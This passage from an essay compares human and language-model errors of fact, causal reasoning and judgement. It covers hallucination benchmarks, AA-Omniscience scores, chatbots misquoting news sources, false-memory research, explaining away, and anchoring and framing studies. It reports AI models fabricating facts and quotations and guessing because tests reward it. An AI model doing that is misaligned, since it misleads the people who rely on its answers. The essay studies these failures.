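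The paper proposes that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust its answers. (It lists the penalty for a 75 per cent threshold as two points, but its own formula gives three.) The paper's case rests on theory and a survey of tests. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model under different marking rules and compare how often they fabricate. The incentives have begun to change. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes a widely used ranking. In its current methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on a factual test counts for 10 per cent of the total score, and not guessing on that test counts for another 5 per cent.

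### How often current models guess

That factual test is AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the method. The model gets no search tools. Its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, and the hallucination rate is

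incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

It measures how often a model guessed on the questions it could not answer correctly. This rate is usually much higher than the share of the model's answers that are false, and the two are easily confused.

The rates for current models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since the third-lowest on the company's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8 per cent.

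For four of the large models, the published figures are enough to work out roughly how many false statements a user would see:

| Model and effort setting | Right, of all questions (%) | Wrong, of all questions (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong, of all right and wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 57 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 50 | 21 |
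| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus, but an answer from Fable is less likely to be wrong. The rate excludes questions that a model answers correctly, and Fable answers more questions correctly.

Which model is best depends on how much harm a false statement does. With a penalty of one point for each false statement, Fable has the highest net score of any model, at 67, and Argon scores 46. If a false statement does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, Fable's score falls to about −29 (79 − 9 × 12) and Argon's to about 30 (48 − 9 × 2). An analyst with time to verify every claim might prefer Fable, while one whose readers will act on the answer directly might do better with Argon.

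A high rate also doesn't prove that a model is bluffing, because the test can't separate wild guesses from reasonable mistakes. About 87 per cent of Fable's right-or-wrong answers were right, so there may have been good reason to expect many of its wrong answers to be correct.

Developers can evidently change how often a model abstains. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, had a rate of 88 per cent on the earlier version of the test. Argon's rate about a year later was 4 per cent. The questions changed between the two versions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

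These figures don't measure error rates in ordinary use. Jackson's team designed the questions so that only an expert would know the answers, and kept them hard for leading models. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* is closer to everyday work. It covers real conversations in which the models could search the web. For gpt-5-thinking, a 2025 model, 4.5 per cent of claims were incorrect, and 4.8 per cent of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the older o3, the figures were 12.7 and 22 per cent.

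### When the model has a source

Search fills many of the gaps left by training, but it also lets a model misreport the pages it finds. A BBC audit published in 2025 tested versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity that are now old. More than half of their answers about the news had significant errors. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that about a fifth of the answers introduced factual mistakes, such as wrong dates or numbers. About one in eight quotations that the chatbots attributed to BBC articles were altered or made up.

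The European Broadcasting Union later ran a larger audit of the same four assistants across many countries and languages. The assistants misrepresented news content in 45 per cent of cases, according to a summary by the data site Voronoi. The audit's own report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), found serious sourcing problems, including missing and incorrect attributions, in 31 per cent of answers. Journalists from the participating broadcasters marked the answers. They were well placed to spot misquotations of their own work, but they also had an interest in how AI companies use it.

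Scientists misreport their sources too. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that checked about 32,000 references in medical papers against the works they cited. The cited work did not properly support the claim in 16.9 per cent of cases, and the error was serious in 8 per cent. The rate had not clearly improved over time. The papers' authors were professionals who had time to check their sources, and reviewers usually read their drafts.

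The BBC checked words inside quotation marks, whereas the medical studies checked whether a reference supported a paraphrased claim, so comparing their figures can't tell us whether chatbots or doctors misquote more often. The medical studies show, however, that a reference in a published paper doesn't guarantee that the claim beside it is accurate.

### How people come to believe false facts

A misquotation may be simple carelessness, but people also sincerely report things that never happened. In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) gave people lists of words related to a word that was not on the list. One list included "bed", "rest" and "awake", but not "sleep". When people wrote down what they remembered, they included the missing word 40 per cent of the time in one experiment and 55 per cent in another. They later recognised the missing words, with high confidence,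 as having been on the lists.

People can remember whole events that never happened. In *The Formation of False Memories* (1995), Loftus and Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of childhood events supplied by a relative, along with an invented account of getting lost in a shopping mall. Seven came to remember the invented event fully or in part. Murphy and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated the study with 123 people and counted false memories in 35 per cent of them. Suggestion from a trusted relative is a strong influence, so these figures don't measure how often people invent events unprompted.

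People also remember a claim but forget where it came from. Brown and Murphy (1989), in *Cryptomnesia*, had groups take turns naming members of a category, such as musical instruments. Later each person tried to recall their own contributions and to think of new ones. Between 3 and 9 per cent of the responses were someone else's. An analyst who forgets that a claim came from an unreliable informant may treat it as established.

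Clinicians use "confabulation" for false memories that patients with brain damage or memory disorders sincerely report. *Spontaneous Confabulation and the Adaptation of Thought to Ongoing Reality* (Schnider, 2003) describes a woman in hospital who insisted that she had to go home and feed her baby, although her child was over 30. *Two Types of Confabulation* (Kopelman, 1987) distinguishes such spontaneous stories from the errors patients make when asked about something they remember poorly. Healthy people also made the second kind of error after they had had time to forget the material.

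### Detail, doubt and origin

People tend to be vaguer when they are unsure of a fact. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, found that people who could choose how precisely to answer gave up some precision to be right more often. In Loftus and Pickrell's study, people also used fewer words to describe the false memory than true ones and rated it as less clear. Models, however, often fabricate specific details. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a complete title with a university and a year, and all the titles and years were wrong.

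People can be just as fluent when they are wrong about their own reasons. Johansson and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces and explain the choice. In some trials the experimenter secretly handed over the face that the person had rejected. People noticed at most 26 per cent of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they had not made as specifically and with as much certainty as they explained their real choices. So a confident tone doesn't distinguish machine error from human error. The lack of one doesn't either, since some models often hedge their wrong answers, as Kelly and colleagues found.

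Repeating a question is a better way to catch factual errors in a model than in a person. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one person's birthday in three attempts, as one would expect if it were choosing among many equally plausible dates. Of the seven people who at first falsely remembered getting lost in a mall, six still did after two more interviews. Each repetition needs a separate conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer may build on it. The test can also miss falsehoods the model learned from its training text, because it may repeat them every time.

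Human errors of memory usually have a traceable origin. Schnider's patient had once had a baby to feed. The word that Roediger and McDermott's subjects falsely remembered was related to every word on the list they had studied. Citation errors can be traced too. *Read Before You Cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2003) examined about 4,300 citations of a well-known paper and found 196 with misprints, but only 45 different misprints. One had appeared 78 times, presumably because people copied the reference from each other's lists. An invented dissertation title may contain fragments of real titles, but there is no original document that it misreports.

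An invented source is harder to check than a misquoted one. A reader who looks up a misquoted article can find the real words and correct the claim, but a reader who looks up an invented source must decide whether it doesn't exist or is merely hard to find. A database search will usually settle this in a minute for a journal article, but it may not for an unpublished report or a remark at a meeting. Errors by assistants that search the web and link to what they found are more like the careless scientist's, because a reader can at least open the page.

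Some researchers prefer the word "confabulation" to "hallucination" for models' fabrications. Like a patient who confabulates, a model fills a gap with something plausible and shows no sign of intending to deceive. The word fits the cause less well, because a patient confabulates when illness or injury has damaged a memory system that used to work, whereas a model fabricates even after training that went as planned.

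Kalai and colleagues suggest a different comparison, with a student who bluffs in an exam because a blank earns nothing. This explains why penalties for wrong answers should matter, and it fits the large differences between developers. There is also evidence that models, like the student, have some warning of their own errors. Earlier research that the paper reviews found signals in models' internal activity that predict whether an answer will be correct. In those cases the model has at least some of the information it needs to abstain, and the developer's task is to train the model to use it. The student learns after leaving school that inventing facts is embarrassing, but most of the tests that developers use still reward models for guessing.

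## Errors about cause and effect

An analyst can have the facts right and still be wrong about why something happened. The analysts who wrote about Iraq in 2002 knew the dimensions and material of the aluminium tubes it was buying, but most misjudged why Iraq wanted them.

Suppose satellite pictures show that a busy foreign port is empty. A dockers' strike or a storm could have emptied it. Strikes and storms are unrelated, so an analyst who hears about a storm before she sees the pictures learns nothing about whether there is a strike. In a case like this, the Markov condition is the rule that one cause carries no information about the other until you know whether the effect happened.

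Once she has seen the pictures, she needs to explain the empty port, and a storm would explain it. If she then learns that there was a storm, she has less reason to believe there was a strike. Psychologists call this explaining away: learning that one possible cause of an observed effect was present lowers belief in the other.

### How far belief should fall

The size of the drop depends on how reliably each cause empties the port and on what else could empty it. A formula called the leaky noisy-OR puts these together. Let C₁ be 1 if there is a strike and 0 if there isn't, and let C₂ do the same for the storm. Then

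P(port is empty) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

Here m₁ and m₂ are the causal strengths, the chances that a strike or a storm would empty the port by itself. The leak, b, is the chance that something else empties it, such as a public holiday or a cyberattack. The port stays busy only if none of these empties it, so the formula multiplies the chances that each one fails to do so and subtracts the product from 1. An absent cause has C = 0, which makes its term 1.

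Take causal strengths of 0.8 and a leak of 0.1. The chance of an empty port is then:

| | No storm | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| No strike | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Strike | 0.82 | 0.964 |

Suppose also that the analyst initially gave the strike and the storm a 50 per cent chance each. By Bayes' rule, her new belief in a strike is the strike number in a column divided by the sum of the two numbers in that column. If there was no storm, it is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.10), or 0.89. If there was a storm, it is 0.964 / (0.964 + 0.82), or 0.54, which is 0.35 lower. This is close to her initial 0.5 because a storm would probably have emptied the port anyway, so the pictures are weak evidence about the dockers.

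The tubes fit the same pattern. Iraq could have bought them for rockets or for centrifuges, so evidence of the rockets should have made analysts less confident in the centrifuge explanation, but most analysts dismissed that evidence.

### Students and models on the same questions

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, asked more than 20 language models 11 questions about cases with two causes and one effect. They compared the models' answers with those of 48 New York University students from an experiment published in 2017. In one version, the students learned that high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. Other versions were about weather and the economy. Each question gave the state of some of the variables and asked how likely another was to be in a given state, on a scale from 0 to 100.

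Nobody told the students or the models how strong the causes were, so no single number was the right answer. The researchers looked for patterns that a consistent reasoner should show. Both students and models passed the easiest check by rating the effect as more likely when more of its causes were present.

The students did worse on the other two checks. Their belief in one cause was only about 0.1 lower when the other cause was present than when it was absent. They also violated the Markov condition. When they knew nothing about the effect, they thought one cause was more likely if the other was present, as if news of a storm made a strike more likely.

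Most of the models explained away more strongly than the students and kept the two causes independent. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) gives counts from an earlier round of the same work. Of 30 models and settings, 27 explained away, 24 of them more strongly than the students. Some smaller models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did not explain away when they answered at once but did when they reasoned step by step.

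Some older models made the human errors to a greater degree. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) tested four models from before 2025. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro rated one cause *more* likely when the other was present, even when the effect had happened. They also violated the Markov condition more than the students did.

That earlier comparison also tested a theory that people make these errors because they reason by imagining only a few examples. According to the theory, they start with an example in which everything happened or nothing did, then change one detail at a time. If they stop early, they have mostly imagined ports with both a strike and a storm or with neither, so the two seem to go together. The theory fitted the students' answers better than the ideal calculation did, with a chain of about four imagined examples. Stopping a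 search too soon is also a likely cause of the simple wrong rules that LeGris and colleagues found in the grid puzzles.

The models' advantage shrinks when a question contains irrelevant text, and real files contain plenty of it. When Dettki, Wu and Rehder added irrelevant sentences, many models explained away less, and violations of the Markov condition became more common, though still less common than among people. Step-by-step reasoning mostly reversed these effects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was hardly affected to begin with. The students never saw the versions with irrelevant sentences, so we don't know how much the additions would have worsened their answers.

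### Causes that nobody mentioned

Some of the students' weak explaining away may not be an error. If the analyst knows that this port is often empty for other reasons and raises the leak from 0.1 to 0.5, her belief in a strike is 0.64 without a storm and 0.52 with one, a drop of only 0.12. A student who silently allowed for other causes of social mobility could reasonably have given similar answers.

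The fitted formulas suggest that the students did allow for unmentioned causes. Dettki and colleagues estimated the leak and the causal strengths that best matched each reasoner's answers. Most models put more weight on the stated causes, and less on unmentioned ones, than the students did. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to treating the stated causes as the only ones, and as certain to produce the effect. The prompts never said whether unmentioned causes counted, so the comparison partly measures how people and models read the question. The students, unlike the models, answered by moving a slider that started at 50, which may have pulled their answers towards the middle and made the drop look smaller.

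However, a larger leak doesn't justify the violations of the Markov condition, so the models did better on that check. The leak covers other ways of producing the effect, which gives no reason to think that the two causes go together.

In real analysis, it is dangerous to treat a list of possible causes as complete, because a reasoner who does so grows more confident in the remaining causes each time it rules one out, even when the true cause was never on the list. Suppose the port is empty and the analyst learns that there was no storm. Her belief in a strike should be 0.89 with a leak of 0.1 and 0.69 with a leak of 0.4. With no leak, it should be 1, because a strike is the only explanation left.

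Files rarely list every cause. Analysts left the real reason for Saddam Hussein's obstruction of the inspectors off their list, perhaps because of mirror-imaging. People can miss the true explanation too, then, but at least the students seem to have allowed for causes that weren't listed. A model might do the same if its user asked it to. Dettki notes that the prompts gave no instruction either way, and that the best allowance for unlisted causes (the "leak") depends on the task. In a logic exercise, it may be zero.

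### The stew and the coffee

The students and models in these studies were given the causal links, but in ordinary life people have to supply them themselves. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested this in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* with short everyday scenes. In one, soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to choose whether the soup gets "warmer" or "colder". The answer is "colder", since the soup isn't on the stove.

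Forty-six language models answered 433 such questions, and 142 people each answered a sample of them. People got 71 per cent right. Gemma 4 31B, a model that anyone can download, did about as well. GPT-5.2 scored 87 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 90 per cent.

People's accuracy depended heavily on details that shouldn't matter. When the stove question was about coffee on the table, 79 per cent of people correctly said that it would get colder. When it was about stew, fewer than 1 per cent did. People were also better at questions about compass directions when the landmark was a city than when it was a painting. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali, and the same is true of a painting. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that people picture a map when they think of a city, but picture a room when they think of a painting, and in a room they think in terms of left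 and right.

The models tended to do badly on the same kinds of question as people. Gemma 4 12B, which matched people best, had an overall accuracy of only 61 per cent. Across question types, its performance had a 0.89 correlation with people's. The correlation was weaker for individual questions. In a follow-up set where the scenes differed only in the object named, it was 0.40, not far above the 0.30 to 0.34 for the grid puzzles.

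Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors. When people in a second group revisited the questions they had missed, they tended to repeat their mistakes and wrote justifications for them. But some of these answers are mistakes only if the question is read very literally. Someone who reads that there is stew on the table and that Ali turns on the stove may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, since there seems to be no other reason to mention the stove, but they have no way to say so in their answer.

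Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the parts of a model that produce the human-like answers. They examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. (They often call them "neurons", though a head is larger than a single artificial neuron.) They ran a model on a question, then ran it again with one word changed. Next, they copied one head's activity from the changed run into the original run and measured how far the answer shifted. They used some changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing a painting with a mountain, and some that should, such as replacing "north" with "south". Comparing the two kinds of shift showed whether a head mainly tracked the content of a scene or its structure.

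The researchers then removed heads from Gemma 4 12B. Its answers quickly became less like people's when they removed the heads that tracked content. Removing the heads that tracked structure made less difference than removing heads at random. The overall pattern was the same across the 15 models they examined. Removing the content heads also reduced accuracy more, so those heads contribute to correct answers as well as mistakes, since answering such questions requires knowledge of everyday things like stoves and soup.

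Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning. Their evidence is strong for the models they examined, because they intervened and saw the answers change, but it is indirect for people, since similar answers can come from different processes. They also couldn't look inside the most accurate models, which were less like people because they avoided common human mistakes. Still, one of these models, DeepSeek-R1, resembled people in that it wrote longer reasoning on questions that more people got wrong.

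Dettki and colleagues found that most models avoid people's causal errors, whereas Studdiford and Lupyan found that models share them. The studies seem to disagree partly because they tested different models. Studdiford and Lupyan tested 46, including 42 open models, many of them small and one as old as GPT-2. In both studies, the strongest models were less prone to the human errors, which appeared mainly in smaller or older models.

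The tasks also differ, because Dettki's questions state the causal links for the reader to apply, while the stew question requires the reader to supply them from memory. In both studies, people may be adding to the information given. They allow for other causes of social mobility, and they assume that Ali means to heat the stew. Such additions help when the information is incomplete but hurt when the question is meant literally.

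Analysts usually have to work out from the evidence whether a causal link exists, because nobody gives them a list of correct links. The models look much less impressive at this task than at reasoning from links they are given.

### Seeing a cause where there is none

Suppose that 100 patients take a pill and 100 don't, with these results:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
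| Took no pill | 40 | 60 |

The recovery rate is 40 per cent either way, so these figures give no reason to think the pill works. People often think it does, an error called the illusion of causality. It is easy to notice the 40 people who took the pill and recovered while forgetting the 40 who recovered without it.

For *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 1,000 medical cases of this kind, each a list of 20 to 100 patients. They asked three models to rate the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). The average rating was 76 for GPT-4o mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models date from 2024, and the researchers didn't ask them to reason step by step. The scale may also have encouraged high ratings, because the right answer was 0, the lowest rating possible. The researchers had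 no human results they considered comparable.

People may have some reason for their illusion. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a review of research on people, describes participants who were given a similar medical case and spontaneously assumed that the untreated patients had stronger immunity or milder illness. If that were true, equal recovery rates would be a sign that the medicine worked. So people's willingness to imagine unmentioned causes makes them cautious about a short list, but it can also lead them to invent support for a link.

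In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), Mai, Shao and colleagues compared nine models with people, using 100 people for each task. In one task, people and models read two ambiguous stories, including one about a surge of emails before a promotion decision. They rated how strongly the events were connected on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". The average rating was 4.34 for people and 5.37 for the models. GPT-5.2, one of the newest models in the test, gave 6.24.

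GPT-5.2 did respond to evidence. Its rating fell to 2.55 when the order of events counted against a connection, and rose to 6.98 when records directly confirmed one. But its rating for the ambiguous stories was much closer to its rating for the confirmed connection than to the middle of the scale. An analyst who treated suggestive timing this way would report many plots that didn't exist. Asking the models to reason step by step helped, but their average rating was still 11 per cent above people's.

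Another of Mai's tasks is harder to interpret. People and GPT-5.2 read 26 statements about the members of one community and 13 about the members of another, with about 69 per cent favourable in each case. When asked to choose a teammate from one of the communities, people picked the smaller one 46 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 picked it 12 per cent of the time. Mai and colleagues treat a clear preference for the larger community as an illusion, but it can be sensible, because a good average is less likely to be luck when it comes from a longer record.

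A further test partly answers this objection. The researchers lowered the larger community's share of favourable statements to 16 out of 24, slightly below the smaller one's 9 out of 13. GPT-5.2 still chose the larger community 69 per cent of the time, so it seems to be influenced by the volume of statements. People didn't take this version of the test, so we don't know whether they would have done better.

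Missing evidence can also lead to errors about cause and effect. In one of the games in *CausalGame* (2026), an AI agent must improve the design of a drone but sees only the drones that survive. If the survivors have damaged wings, that may show only that a drone can survive being hit there, while drones hit elsewhere never come back. Strengthening the wings, the natural response, may therefore be the wrong fix. None of the agents tested reasoned reliably about cause and effect in these games.

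### Finding causes by experiment

When observation misleads, the usual remedy is to experiment. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave people and models a machine and four objects, some of which were "nexioms" that could switch it on. Depending on the rule, the machine switched on when any nexiom was placed on it, or only when all of them were. Players could test any combination of objects before naming the nexioms and the rule.

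Earlier research had found that adults tend to assume one cause alone is enough to produce an effect, even when the evidence points to causes that must act together. Preschool children do better on such problems. An analyst who makes the same assumption as other adults might look for a single cause of a government's fall when it took both an unpaid army and a failed harvest.

The table gives the share of attempts in which the player got both the nexioms and the rule right:

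| | Any nexiom is enough (%) | All are needed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92 |
| People | 94 | 67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 | 42 |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 100 | 33 |
| o4-mini | 75 | 25 |
| DeepSeek chat | 46 | 4 |

Every player did worse when all the nexioms were needed, partly because that problem is harder. Testing one object at a time soon identifies the nexioms if any one of them is enough, but if two are needed, every single-object test fails and the player has to search through combinations. Most models lost more accuracy than people did, but GPT-5 beat the average person under both rules. Each model made only 24 attempts per rule, so small differences between models mean little.

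Samiei's team also had people watch tests that someone else had chosen. When all the nexioms were needed, 69 per cent of those who ran their own tests picked out the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of those who watched the same tests. Most analysts are in the watchers' position, because they can ask for a satellite picture but can't call a strike to see whether the port empties.

**Choosing what to test.** People who can experiment often choose tests they expect to confirm their guess. In a 1960 study, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. They could propose other triples and learn whether each one fitted. The rule was any three increasing numbers, but many people guessed something narrower, such as even numbers, and kept proposing triples that fitted their guess. Only six got the rule right on their first announcement. Those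 six had proposed far more triples that did not fit their guess than the others had.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, set similar problems for eleven models and settings and found the same habit. Success rates ranged from 6 per cent for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that tried more often to disprove their own guesses generally did better. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success rate from 33 to 41 per cent even though the model then tried to disprove its guesses less often, so reasoning seems to have helped by producing better guesses.

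The researchers then tried two remedies designed for people. They told the models either to propose a triple opposite in some way to the last, or to look for two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. With these instructions, the reasoning models' average success rose from 42 to 56 per cent. That doesn't prove that the error has the same cause in models as in people. A confirming test also isn't always a bad one, because a triple that fits the guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower.

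A reasoner can run a good test and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on artificial networks of 20 invented genes, each with one hidden fault. The models could raise, lower or block genes and observe the effects, and then had to name the fault and propose a repair. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 networks of medium difficulty but scored only 55 per cent on naming the fault. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also repaired all 20 but scored 35 per cent. This is possible because a change further down the chain can cancel out a fault without removing it, as a painkiller can relieve a headache whatever caused it.

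The models had usually seen the evidence they needed. When the first symptoms fitted more than one fault and a test could tell those faults apart, the models ran such a test before giving a diagnosis in 91 per cent of sessions. They named the right fault in only 30 per cent of those sessions. In one case, three tests in a row gave evidence against a fault in a gene called G008. The model ran 14 more experiments, still blamed G008, and then repaired the network successfully.

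To find which step of the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues showed the models complete records of past investigations and two candidate faults. When the researchers also told the models what result each fault would produce in every experiment, the models chose correctly 88 to 100 per cent of the time. When the models had to work out those results themselves, accuracy fell to between 51 and 74 per cent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the weakest models were barely using the records.

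Heuer wanted analysts to take this step when he warned them about evidence that fits every explanation. To know whether a report favours one hypothesis, an analyst must work out what she would expect to see if each of the others were true. The models were also poor at recognising evidence that favoured neither side. When two faults predicted almost the same reading, the models usually picked the one whose prediction was slightly closer to the actual reading. In only 30 to 53 per cent of these cases did they call the result uninformative.

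Models named the fault correctly 71 per cent of the time when they had pushed the faulty gene or signal both up and down, compared with 4 per cent when they had pushed it in only one direction. The second test isn't necessarily what made the difference, because models that already suspected the right gene may have tested it more thoroughly. Gogleva and colleagues didn't give the task to people, and biologists might also repair more networks than they could explain. But a customer who sees a model's recommendation succeed shouldn't take that as proof that the model's explanation is correct.

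## Biases of judgement: anchoring, framing and base rates

An analyst who has the facts and the causes right must still turn them into a judgement, such as a probability, a figure or a choice between options. Irrelevant details can change that judgement. Suppose two groups of analysts estimate how many soldiers a country could mobilise in a month. Their files are identical except for the reference number on the cover, which is 200 for one group and 900 for the other. If the second group's estimates are higher on average, the reference number has biased them.

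Researchers measure most biases of judgement by writing two versions of a case that differ only in something irrelevant, collecting many answers to each and comparing the averages. The method works even when nobody knows the right answer, as is usually true in analysis.

### A score for bias

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, turns the comparison into a score:

s = k × (average answer with the irrelevant detail − average answer without it) / (n − 1)

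n is the number of points on the answer scale, so n − 1 is the furthest an answer could move. The direction, k, is +1 if the detail pushes people's answers up the scale and −1 if it pushes them down, so a positive score means that the model's answers moved in the same direction as people's. If a model's answers on an 11-point scale average 5.0 without a high anchor and 7.0 with one, the score is 2.0/10, or 0.2. The same shift would score −0.2 if the detail pushed people's answers down the scale.

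Kraishan took 30 short business scenarios, five for each of six biases, from the 30,000 tests that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) published with *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Seven models answered each version of each scenario ten times, for 12,350 calls. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Qwen3.

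| Bias | What it means | Average score | Reliable across scenarios? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Staying too close to a number just seen | +0.16 | Yes |
| Availability | Judging frequency by what comes to mind | −0.04 | No |
| Escalation | Putting more into a failing project because of past spending | −0.07 | No |
| Confirmation | Favouring evidence for one's own view | −0.14 | No |
| Framing | Choosing differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or losses | −0.34 | Yes |
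| Loss aversion | Weighing losses more than equal gains | −0.59 | No |

Anchoring scores were positive in every model, ranging from 0.11 to 0.20. Scores for framing, escalation, confirmation and loss aversion were negative in every model, so the models leaned the opposite way from people on these scenarios. But each bias had only five scenarios, and only the framing reversal stands out clearly from the variation between them.

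Kraishan argues that the choice of scenarios alone would not bias all seven models in the same direction. But all seven answered the same scenarios, so anything odd about those scenarios would affect every model. Malberg and colleagues drew on the same collection and found that models were biased in the same direction as humans. The loss-aversion score is also hard to interpret. Kraishan notes that a model would get a negative score if it chose the option with the better average payoff, so the score can count a sensible choice as a bias.

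Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. The reasoning models were slightly more biased than their counterparts, by 0.03 on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. But the test covered only short reasoning. Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 tokens, yet GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 on average whatever the limit, and the limits had no effect on DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned for longer when the limit was higher, and it averaged no more than 620 tokens.

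Reasoning does not always help, as an older case shows. CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?* describes experiments in which GPT-4 had to decide how much stock a shop should order. It would calculate the best quantity correctly and then change it, citing risk, even when no order could lose money.

Kraishan's models are all much weaker than the strongest available today, which may well do better. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports human-like bias in 18 to 57 per cent of the answers from 45 models, with less bias in larger models.

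### Anchoring

Kraishan tested no people, so a direct comparison requires another study. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) adapts a human experiment for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. In the human experiment, people rolled two dice before proposing a criminal sentence. Those who rolled a total of 3 proposed 5.28 months on average, and those who rolled 9 proposed 7.81. When the total in Jev's prompt rose from 3 to 9, its average sentence for a shoplifter rose from 6.25 to 6.55 months. That is about an eighth of the human effect, although Jev's scale ran only from 3 to 9 months, which left less room for extreme answers.

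*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested anchoring on factual questions. Each prompt included a number about 1.5 times too high or too low, described as coming from a random number generator. On Jhang's index, 0 means the number had no effect on the model's estimate and 1 means the estimate moved in full proportion to it. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 0.95, while the larger gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also scored low. Part of the reason is that strong models can often already answer the questions correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could answer so many that Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for them.

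An analyst's questions rarely have answers that a model could have learned. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and gave way when they were unsure, whether or not they were right. Tests on known facts may therefore understate how far an anchor would move a model's forecast or estimate. In Kraishan's scenarios, which had no correct answer to recall, the anchor affected every model.

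### Framing

In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people, 72 per cent, chose the certain option. When the same option was described as 400 certain deaths, only 22 per cent chose it.

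Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave four scenarios of this kind to models that had to answer without reasoning first. In some runs, a model could first read cards with details such as each option's cost, timing and side effects. The table shows by how many percentage points the share choosing the safe option fell when the wording changed from gains to losses:

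| Model | No cards | Two cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |

Among 198 students, the gap was 19 points in decisions made after reading at most one card. All six models had larger gaps when they read no cards. The human figure is rough, because the students saw the gain scenarios first and the loss scenarios were about different subjects. The benefit of the cards is also uncertain, because most cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble. A model that acted on those reasons would choose the safe option under either wording, so its gap would shrink even if it were as sensitive to wording as before.

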